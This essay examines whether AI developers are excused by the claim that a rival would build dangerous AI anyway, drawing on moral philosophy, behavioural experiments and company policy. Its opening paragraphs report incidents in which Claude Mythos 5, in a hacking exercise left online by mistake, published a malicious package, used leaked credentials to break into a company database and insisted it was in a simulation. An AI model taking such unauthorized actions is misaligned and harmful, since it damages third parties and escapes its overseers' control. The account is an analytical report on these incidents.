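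Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. In each, Claude was attempting a hacking exercise that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not.

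Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. When researchers recreated part of the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

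The company with the best safety rating released a model with a serious fault that its own tests had missed. This is strong evidence that a careful developer can fail, but weak evidence about whether it fails less often than others. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents, and a company that searched less thoroughly would have fewer incidents to report. A fair comparison would need the same outsiders to run the same search at all four companies.

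## Whether being replaceable excuses the builder

Suppose a company is right that another developer would build the same system just as soon and less carefully, and that nobody can persuade that developer to stop. It still doesn't follow that the company is morally permitted to build the system. A hired killer does wrong even if the client would otherwise hire another. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about what, if anything, being replaceable excuses, mostly using examples about weapons.

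### George and his keener rival

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the research will go on without George, and that the job would otherwise go to someone without his scruples, who would probably pursue the work more zealously. The older man wants George partly because he is alarmed by this other candidate.

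This is the replacement argument, including the worse-builder claim. A utilitarian, who thinks we should always do whatever brings about the most happiness overall, would tell George to take the job. Williams thinks this is wrong because it disregards George's integrity, the connection between his actions and the convictions he has built his life around. Utilitarians treat George's opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among many, and here the others outweigh it only because of what another chemist plans to do. Williams finds it absurd to demand that people abandon their deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would bring about more happiness.

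Williams did not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks Jim probably should, though he denies that this is obvious. He suggests that the two cases differ partly because the people Jim could save are real and standing in front of him. The villagers are also begging Jim to accept, whereas most of the people AI puts at risk have not been asked.

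The integrity objection applies to fewer people in AI than we might expect. An engineer who believes that nobody should build superintelligence would, like George, go against their convictions by helping to build it. But Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases, acts on his convictions by building it. The objection gives some employees a reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that their company is doing wrong.

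Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can call George squeamish, because he keeps his conscience clean while a keener chemist develops weapons that will kill other people. Williams answers that George's discomfort expresses his judgment that the work is wrong, and isn't just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other feelings. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that this judgment is mistaken. That seems right, but George still needs an argument that his judgment is correct.

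### The effects that people overlook

In his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover defends the consequentialist side. He recognizes how much the excuse would permit, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. But he thinks it is sometimes sound, and tries to work out when.

Glover begins with people who say that their acts make only a tiny difference. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty about this, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a company that raises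 the chance of human extinction is responsible for doing so, even if the increase is too small for anyone to notice.

If someone else would do exactly the same thing, even this small difference seems to disappear. Glover then looks for side effects. A scientist deciding whether to take a job like George's should consider several:

- He could do useful research instead. The other candidates might not look for useful work if he took the job, so society could lose a good project.
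- If he refuses on principle, he may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues. A rival who merely failed to get the job would not.
- He can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without losing it, he has to deceive his employer constantly. The dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life, and self-disgust may wear down his morals.

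The last of these is a warning to anyone who joins an AI company in order to slow it down from the inside.

Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too, but nobody can tell beforehand which sales will start a collapse. Similarly, one engineer's resignation might make it easier for another to resign, and one careful company's entry into the race might encourage another to enter.

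Glover admits that refusing sometimes has no significant side effects. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might change nothing by refusing, and in that case Glover accepts the excuse. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks that people who live by this may keep their hands clean at others' expense. He recalls Dostoevsky's story of a wicked woman who once gave an onion to a beggar. An angel uses an onion to pull her from a lake of fire, and other sinners catch hold of her, hoping to escape too. She kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks.

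Glover contrasts his obscure scientist with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose refusal could have mattered a great deal. The heads of AI companies are more like Russell. When Amodei called for a slower pace, three of his rivals responded the same day. So the excuse may be sound for a junior engineer but not for the chief executive working on the same model.

### Two developers who cite each other

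A common reply to the excuse is to ask what would happen if everyone used it. Glover doubts that this reply works. The scientist's full policy is to take a weapons job only when an equally able person would otherwise take it, and if everyone followed this policy, the same research would go on.

Derek Parfit has a better reply in the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we considered only the effects of each act, we would conclude that neither did wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference on its own. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

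Now suppose that two invented companies, Elm and Fir, will each finish a dangerous AI system in 2030, and that nobody else could finish one before 2040:

| Who stops | When the system arrives |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2030 |
| Elm alone | 2030 |
| Fir alone | 2030 |
| Both | 2040 |

Suppose two developers, Elm and Fir, are racing to build advanced AI. Each correctly says that stopping alone would not change when it arrives, because the other would still build it. But together they deprive the world of ten years to prepare, which an agreement between them to stop would have saved.

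But both excuses are true only if each company would carry on after the other stopped. If Fir would stop when Elm did, Elm could delay the system by ten years by stopping, so Elm's excuse would be false. Williams imagines the captain telling Jim, "you leave me with no alternative", and remarks that this would be a lie. Elm and Fir, by contrast, do prevent each other from changing the date alone, but each is also part of the other's reason for continuing.

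In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life only by doing something that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y does it because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit thinks that Y acts rightly and that X alone is responsible, because the man would have lived if X had not poisoned him. Similarly, if Fir would stop as soon as Elm did, but Elm would never stop, then Elm is the one responsible for losing the ten years. A company that wants to escape blame as Fir does therefore has to be willing to stop when its rivals do. Its claim that it would stop is more believable if it commits to this publicly and lets outsiders check.

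A consequentialist might answer that none of this helps Fir's directors decide what to do today, because Fir saves nobody by stopping if Elm will continue regardless. Parfit agrees that what other people will do often matters. If you are one of four people who can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and a fifth person will take your place, you should go and save ten people elsewhere. But Elm and Fir are still doing something together that they ought not to do, and this gives both a reason to seek an agreement.

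The miners' case also suggests that an engineer whom her employer could easily replace should ask where she would be harder to replace.

### Selling weapons that someone else would sell

In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British tear gas on peaceful pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, Britain's foreign secretary, thought it hardly mattered where the gas came from, since the police could have bought it from the United States. James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the *inconsequence argument*, which holds that a sale to an oppressive government is permissible if it leaves the government's victims no worse off than they would otherwise have been. He replies that such sales often do make the victims worse off.

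An extra arms seller can push prices down, so that the buying government can afford more weapons. Other sellers might also be unable to supply the same quantity at the same time, or might lose their export licences. A minister who points to another willing seller has therefore done little to show that the sale makes no difference. Christensen adds that buyers usually choose a supplier for a reason, such as price or quality, so officials should presume that a sale makes a difference until the evidence shows otherwise. Britain sometimes issued licences with no limit on quantity, and without knowing how much it had allowed companies to sell, the government couldn't know that the sales changed nothing.

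The same presumption seems reasonable for AI. Customers who choose one company's model over its rivals' presumably get something they could not get elsewhere at that price, and some of them will use the model to do harm.

Christensen also describes an *expressed harm*, which arms sales can cause even if every shipment merely replaces another. People who live under an oppressive government may reasonably take a sale as a sign that the seller doesn't care what happens to them. A scrupulous exporter might sell only when it expects the sale to make no difference, but the victims usually can't tell it from an exporter that would sell regardless. Offers to sell add to this harm even when the sales themselves would replace one another. If five countries invite the same dictator to their arms fairs, each invitation is a separate insult to his victims.

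A consequentialist can count these insults as harms, as Christensen intends, and still think other effects outweigh them. In the case of AI, other effects probably would. It may be insulting to hear several companies announce that they are building something that might kill you, but even a small reduction in the chance of extinction would matter more. Christensen's points about price, quantity and timing are more important here.

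### Complicity and rights

Being complicit means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by contributing to it. In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) argues that people can be complicit even if the wrong would have happened without them. If you lend a burglar tools and he uses them to break into a house, you are an accomplice, even if he could have got in without them.

Gardner applies a similar idea to the arms dealer who says someone else would make the sale if he didn't. The dealer is responsible for his own sales in a way he isn't for his competitors'. He can't subtract the sales he prevents from the sales he makes and conclude that he has nothing to answer for. He may cite his competitors' sales to justify his own only if he sells in order to prevent theirs, and arms dealers plainly don't sell for that reason.

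By this standard, an AI company must justify building its own dangerous system, and its engineers, investors and chip suppliers must justify helping. They might succeed. A company can offer keeping out a worse builder as its justification, but only if that is its actual reason and it would not build the same system without rivals.

A consequentialist will ask why it matters who did the work if the result is the same. Gardner replies that any moral theory has to guide each person's actions, so it already makes each of us specially responsible for our own. A consequentialist could accept this and still hold that each of us should do whatever leaves the world best. Complicity may therefore be more useful for deciding who owes an explanation than for deciding what a replaceable person should do.

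Christensen discusses a case from Victor Tadros that supports a stronger objection. A soldier is about to kill a villager. If Jim kills the villager instead, Jim will receive some jelly beans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager dies either way, yet it is surely wrong for Jim to kill him. The villager has a right not to be killed by Jim, and he keeps that right even though the soldier plans to kill him. Someone could object in the same way to a company that, for profit, exposes billions of people to a risk of death without their consent.

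The cases differ in that Jim uses the villager's death to get his reward, whereas AI companies merely foresee that their work may kill people. Christensen makes this point about arms exporters. A consequentialist can add that a right not to be put at risk protects nobody if the same risk is coming anyway, and that everyone should want a company to go ahead if it makes the risk smaller. This is a good defence of a company that is safer than its replacement, but not of one that is equally dangerous, whose only justification is a reward like Jim's jelly beans.

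### Supplying in order to limit the harm

British ministers offered a more ambitious defence of selling arms to Saudi Arabia, whose air force was killing civilians in Yemen. They said the sales gave Britain influence, which it used to encourage the Saudis to obey the laws of war. Another supplier would presumably have used its influence less well. This argument closely resembles the case for a careful AI company, and Christensen examines it in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*.

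He accepts that such arguments can work. In one of his examples, a terrorist is running into a crowded market, and only Chris can shoot him. Anne and Ben each have a gun they could throw to Chris, but both guns are so inaccurate that a shot would do more harm than good. Anne has good reason to believe that if she doesn't throw hers, Ben will throw his, which is even less accurate, and Chris will use it. Anne seems to act permissibly by throwing hers. She contributes to an unjust harm in order to make it smaller, and the people she endangers are safer than they would otherwise have been.

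Britain's case is harder to defend, because it has to do more good than its replacement would and also make up for the costs of its own involvement. Christensen lists four:

1. If Britain sells more cheaply than others, the Saudis can buy more weapons.
2. Britain gives up the chance to stop selling and persuade others to join it. Even if one supplier always remained, having fewer of them would probably raise prices. Germany's refusal to sell also threatened British deliveries, because the two countries make the Eurofighter jet together with Italy and Spain.
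3. The sales weaken the Arms Trade Treaty, which Britain has ratified.
4. They show the Saudis that they can carry on as before and still do business. Other sellers encourage them too, but that adds to Britain's encouragement instead of replacing it.

A careful AI company can do similar harm by speeding up its rivals, weakening efforts to organize a joint halt, lobbying for laws that suit it, or making dangerous work respectable.

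Christensen puts the burden of proof on the supplier, particularly when nobody knows who would replace it. Suppose an AI company's replacement has a 70% chance of being reckless, with a 30% risk of causing a disaster, and a 30% chance of being very careful, with a 10% risk. The replacement's average risk is then 24%. A company whose own risk is 25% makes disaster slightly more likely by taking the replacement's place, even though it is probably the more careful of the two.

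Influence also brings obligations, because anyone who can rescue people from severe harm without unreasonable sacrifice has a duty to do so. A supplier that gains more power to help must therefore use it. Christensen finds no sign that Britain used its influence nearly enough, and rejects influence as a defence of the sales. By the same reasoning, a company that builds AI to influence laws and rivals must keep using that influence even when it loses money by doing so.

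### Taking a worse actor's place

In *The Moral Problem of Worse Actors*, Scott Wisor sets out when someone may do what would normally be wrong because a worse person would otherwise do it. His problem arises under four conditions:

1. The other person will act if you do not.
2. The results would then be much worse.
3. You can easily and reliably foresee both of these things.
4. Only one of you can act, so by acting you prevent the other from doing so.

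Wisor thinks that the larger the difference in results, the easier it is to justify acting, and that a very large difference can even make it a duty. If George's refusal would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths, no plausible moral theory could ignore them. But results can't be all that matters. Suppose that if a commander refused to massacre a thousand villagers, his deputy would do it and also break someone's finger. It is absurd to say that the commander must carry out the massacre himself to save the finger.

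AI companies have the most trouble meeting the fourth condition. If George takes the job, his rival can't have it. When the oil company Talisman left Sudan, an Indian company with less interest in human rights bought its share of the business, so Talisman could have kept it out by staying. But Anthropic's entry into the race did not stop OpenAI from building AI. Wisor explicitly leaves out cases where each extra seller adds to the harm. A new AI company might take some customers, staff and chips from worse developers, but it would only partly replace them. His argument better fits an engineer deciding whether to fill a vacancy.

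Someone who takes a worse actor's place also acquires duties to say openly that the work is objectionable, do it as harmlessly as they can, support rules that would make such choices rarer, and compensate the people they harm. George might give part of his salary to charities for survivors of war. If he keeps accepting promotions and larger bonuses for his productivity, he evidently doesn't take his objections seriously. An AI company can't compensate anyone for human extinction, so its duty to support effective regulation matters more.

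A strict consequentialist would not object to an act that had the best available results. But they could still support Wisor's duties, because those duties make the excuse more burdensome for people who use it insincerely.

### Going faster than the replacement

Being replaceable can remove much of the consequentialist objection to building AI if the side effects are small and the replacement would be at least as dangerous. The objections about complicity and rights remain, though a builder who reduces the danger has a serious answer to them.

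Even then, the excuse covers only what the replacement would have done. George can defend taking the job because his rival would work with greater zeal, but he loses that defence if he develops the weapons faster than his rival would have. Similarly, a company that finishes a dangerous system in 2030, when its replacement would have finished in 2032, can't use the excuse to justify building it two years earlier.

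A consequentialist might still defend the company's speed by citing what it would do with its lead or the benefits of having AI sooner, but not by saying that the company is replaceable.

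## Whether the argument is self-serving

Companies that justify building dangerous AI by saying someone else would build it anyway usually expect to make a great deal of money from it. That doesn't prove them wrong, but they would probably say it whether or not it was true, so their saying it is hardly evidence. Better evidence comes from experiments on how people use this excuse, and from whether companies act as if they believe it.

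### Ten euros or a mouse

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people in Germany a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died, so the experiment saved some. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46%) took the money. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers in these pairs, 26 (72%) settled for €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% of sellers did.

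Falk suggested that traders in a large market can tell themselves someone else will make the deal if they don't. But the results are poor evidence for this. A seller with only one possible buyer could save the mouse by refusing, yet these sellers made the deal almost as often as those in the large market.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a simpler explanation. Falk and Szech's traders had ten rounds in which to give in, while the people deciding alone had one. Bartling and colleagues ran a similar experiment with students in Zurich, replacing the mouse with a donation that paid for a leprosy patient's surgery. They varied the market and the number of rounds separately, and counted how many people would give up the donation for 10 francs or less at least once:

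| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41% | 69% |
| **Bargaining in a market** | 42% | 75% |

The extra rounds made a large difference, and the market made little or none.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested the excuse more directly. They put 128 people into groups of eight and offered each person €10. If even one member of a group took the money, eight mice died. In the groups, 59% of people took it, compared with 46% of those who decided alone about one mouse. The mice died in every group. When the researchers replaced the mice with donations to a children's cancer charity, 58% of people in groups took the money, compared with 40% of those deciding alone. The share in groups rose by 12.5 points when they played again.

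The excuse was true in these groups, because even if the other seven had each refused as often as people did alone, all seven would have refused only about 1% of the time. People tended to overestimate how much their own refusal would achieve, and onlookers with nothing to gain made much the same mistake. So the participants mostly acted on a true excuse rather than persuading themselves of a false one. About 18% of those certain that refusing would change nothing still refused.

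### When people disapprove and do it anyway

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, set up markets in which each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. When each trader could make only one trade, refusing could save a donation, and only 16% tried to make trades that earned them very little. When any trader could serve the entire market, refusing achieved almost nothing, and 83% tried to make such trades. Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in both cases. They also traded more when the researchers led them to expect more trading by others, which is good evidence that the excuse that others would trade anyway affected their behaviour.

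Social disapproval may sometimes limit the excuse. Bartling and Özdemir's 2017 draft of *The limits to moral erosion in markets* reported that people used the "replacement excuse" when no social norm condemned the selfish act, but not when one did. The version published in 2023 is more cautious, and concludes only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. Ziegler and colleagues' traders plainly ignored their own disapproval, so a norm may need to be very strong, or carry a penalty, to make much difference.

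The effect extends beyond students. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) surveyed 2,369 people chosen to represent the German population. One question offered a choice between a train from Munich to Paris and a flight that was €25 cheaper but emitted 156 kg more carbon dioxide. Some participants read that the plane would fly anyway and that someone else might take the seat. A randomly chosen fifth of participants had one of their choices carried out, as either a cash payment or a donation to reduce emissions. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports the completed study, which found that such statements increased selfish choices and made them seem more common and more acceptable.

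Holzmann also tested whether the excuse affects people's support for regulation. Making buyers replaceable lowered their support for a carbon price by five percentage points if the revenue went into the general state budget, and did not clearly change it under two other ways of using the money. Support did not rise even though replaceable buyers have an extra reason to want a rule that covers everyone, since they can't reduce emissions by refusing to buy something that another buyer will take.

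### From the laboratory to companies and states

Executives use the excuse too. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, who went to prison after helping hide the company's losses. He said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this didn't excuse him.

Still, we can't apply the percentages from these experiments to AI companies. A chief executive can make billions instead of ten euros, which should make the excuse more tempting. But the possible harm is much worse than the death of a mouse, and the executive acts in public and answers to a board.

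A more important difference is that the experimenters' rules made it fairly easy to work out whether refusing would help. An AI company has to estimate how soon a rival would replace it, and nobody can check the estimate. This leaves much more room for wishful thinking, so the experiments may understate the problem.

Economists also disagree about whether competition makes companies less moral. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) built a model in which even intense competition does not weaken the ethics of companies that care about consequences. In *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) reply that this depends on everyone knowing how each company behaves. If customers have only a general impression of the industry, a careful company pays the full cost of its care but shares the improved reputation with its rivals. That seems to fit AI, where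 customers can't see many of the most important precautions.

None of these experiments involved governments. Officials rarely get rich from a race, but they can gain votes and larger budgets, as Kennedy and the American air force did from the missile gap.

### Who gains from the argument

The leading AI companies have such high valuations largely because investors expect them to stay near the front of the field. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026 and boasting of a market worth $30 trillion. A company that stopped believing the replacement argument might have to give up much of its valuation.

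Employees also have a stake. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of their shares. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge greatly reduces what they stand to gain financially, though they can still enjoy running one of the most powerful companies in the world.

Companies also use the argument to ask for favours that have little to do with preventing catastrophe. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to override state AI laws and protect developers' right to train on copyrighted work, warning that America could otherwise lose the race to China. Using copyrighted books without paying would save OpenAI a lot of money regardless of what China did. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new political fund, Leading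 the Future, which had more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules.

Hyams calls the claim that slowing down would hand victory to China a "self-serving con". He points out that many of its loudest supporters have money in AI, and argues that officials who really feared Chinese AI would not let Nvidia sell China chips. Some officials reply that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which makes sense if the two countries are competing for market share rather than world domination.

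### Karpf and Goertzel on Amodei

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but that his commercial ambitions outweigh his fears, because he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals for slowing AI down all benefit Anthropic. For example, Anthropic already follows many of the testing practices that Amodei wants the law to require, so its rivals would have to change more than it would. Karpf adds that Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they became inconvenient. He wants regulators to write the rules without letting the industry shape them.

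Goertzel (2026) thinks sincere worry and "crass self-interest" are mixed in Amodei, as in most people. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* argues that evolution gave us both selfish and cooperative motives, and that living among millions of strangers makes them harder to reconcile. To avoid the pain of failing to reconcile them, we tell ourselves flattering stories about why we act. Amodei could therefore sincerely believe that he builds AI for everyone's sake and still be wrong about his own motives.

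This is plausible, but it applies equally to Amodei's critics, as Goertzel accepts when he includes himself. It gives us a reason to distrust anybody's account of their own motives, though we can't use it to work out how soon a rival would replace Anthropic.

The best answer to Karpf is that even a sincere company's proposals would probably benefit it. If Anthropic adopted a precaution because it thought every AI company should, a law requiring that precaution would cost Anthropic less than its rivals. We learn more from what the company does when its interests and its stated beliefs conflict. In November, two months after Karpf wrote, Anthropic delayed training its next model without any promise that rivals would follow, and Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models, including Anthropic's.

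Karpf's complaint about the share sale has held up better. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic had filed to go public. OpenAI had postponed its own public share sale, although Karpf trusts Altman much less than Amodei.

### Would they stop if their rivals stopped?

If someone builds AI only because a rival would, they have no reason to continue once every rival has stopped. If they would continue anyway, they must have another reason, such as profit or the hope of curing diseases. That reason may be a good one, but they should defend it openly instead of blaming their rivals.

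OpenAI made an unusually strong promise in its 2018 charter. It would stop competing with a rival that was close to AGI and help it instead, but only if the rival was careful and shared OpenAI's values. OpenAI suggested that the promise might apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, and left the details to be settled case by case.

OpenAI has never publicly acted on this promise, even though Anthropic has the best safety grade in the industry and models at least as capable as OpenAI's. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is hardly ahead, or that the two companies' values differ. Both replies are reasonable, but the promise is weak because OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies. The promise also works best when one project is clearly ahead, and the leading projects are now nearly level.

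In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped this promise in February 2026. In the new policy, it warned that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises to stop alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company now lists what it will do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Time reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

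This makes the replacement argument company policy, and a company that sincerely believed the argument might well write such a policy. But Anthropic gave up little by making the original promise in 2023, and withdrew it as its models became powerful enough for the promise to matter. A rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next promise should take into account both that history and the costly training delay in November.

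### Do they seek agreements that others can check?

If rivals are the only obstacle to stopping, an agreement that binds them is extremely valuable. Someone who makes this argument sincerely should therefore work hard to get one and want outsiders to be able to check that it is being followed.

Anthropic does fairly well on this test. It committed to admitting outside evaluators before its rivals had agreed to do the same. In February 2026 it also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The draft bill that leaked in the autumn counts somewhat against it, because the bill would have overridden many state laws.

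OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman discussed a coordinated pause with his staff before Amodei's September essay, and the company has begun to admit evaluators. But Brockman's political fund works against binding rules that would make a pause easier to enforce.

The Trump administration's use of the argument looks self-serving. The administration says that China will not slow down, but it does not seem to have asked Xi for a joint limit on AI development.

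### Do they go only as fast as their rivals require?

Suppose a company has time to test a model and still finish ahead of any rival it considers reckless. If it releases the model immediately anyway, fear of that rival can't be the whole explanation. A company that says it needs a margin in case its rival has secret models should be able to say how large that margin must be.

By this standard, American officials can't justify opposing short safety tests by pointing to China, whose models are months behind.

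The companies have a better excuse, because their closest American competitors are often only weeks or a few months behind. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore more impressive than its small effect on the date of dangerous AI would suggest. But it is only one delay, and a company about to sell shares to the public may benefit from looking responsible. OpenAI's pauses after its models broke into other systems are weaker evidence of sincerity, since almost any company would want to investigate such an incident.

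### What the people inside believe

The behaviour of AI companies' employees makes it hard to believe that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, as some outsiders suspect. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

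Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, a small fraction of the thousands who work at these companies. Worried employees may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. But an employee who owns shares gains nothing by telling the press that the company's best product may be impossible to sell.

Resigning publicly can also cost employees money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' shares. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned that May, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so he was objecting to OpenAI rather than to building AI. Hyams reports that Jacob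 Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

These fears seem sincere, but sincere fear can make people more likely to accept a weak argument. Unlike a colleague who thinks AI is harmless, an engineer who thinks it might kill her children needs an excuse for building it, so she badly needs to believe that the danger would come just as soon without her. Resignations may also leave the remaining staff more convinced of the argument as a group, if the people who doubt it most leave first.

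### The critics' motives

Critics of the argument can have interests too. Hyams sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a political fund that supports AI regulation. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI and leads a project that competes with the large companies' approach. Former employees who warn about AI can gain attention and a new career, and politicians can win votes by attacking unpopular technology companies.

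As with the companies, this is a reason to check what they say. Hyams writes that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. Anyone can compare that figure with Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership, and its accuracy doesn't depend on who funds Guardrails Alliance. Nobody can make a similar check of Anthropic's private estimate of how soon a rival would replace it, so the company's motives matter much more there.
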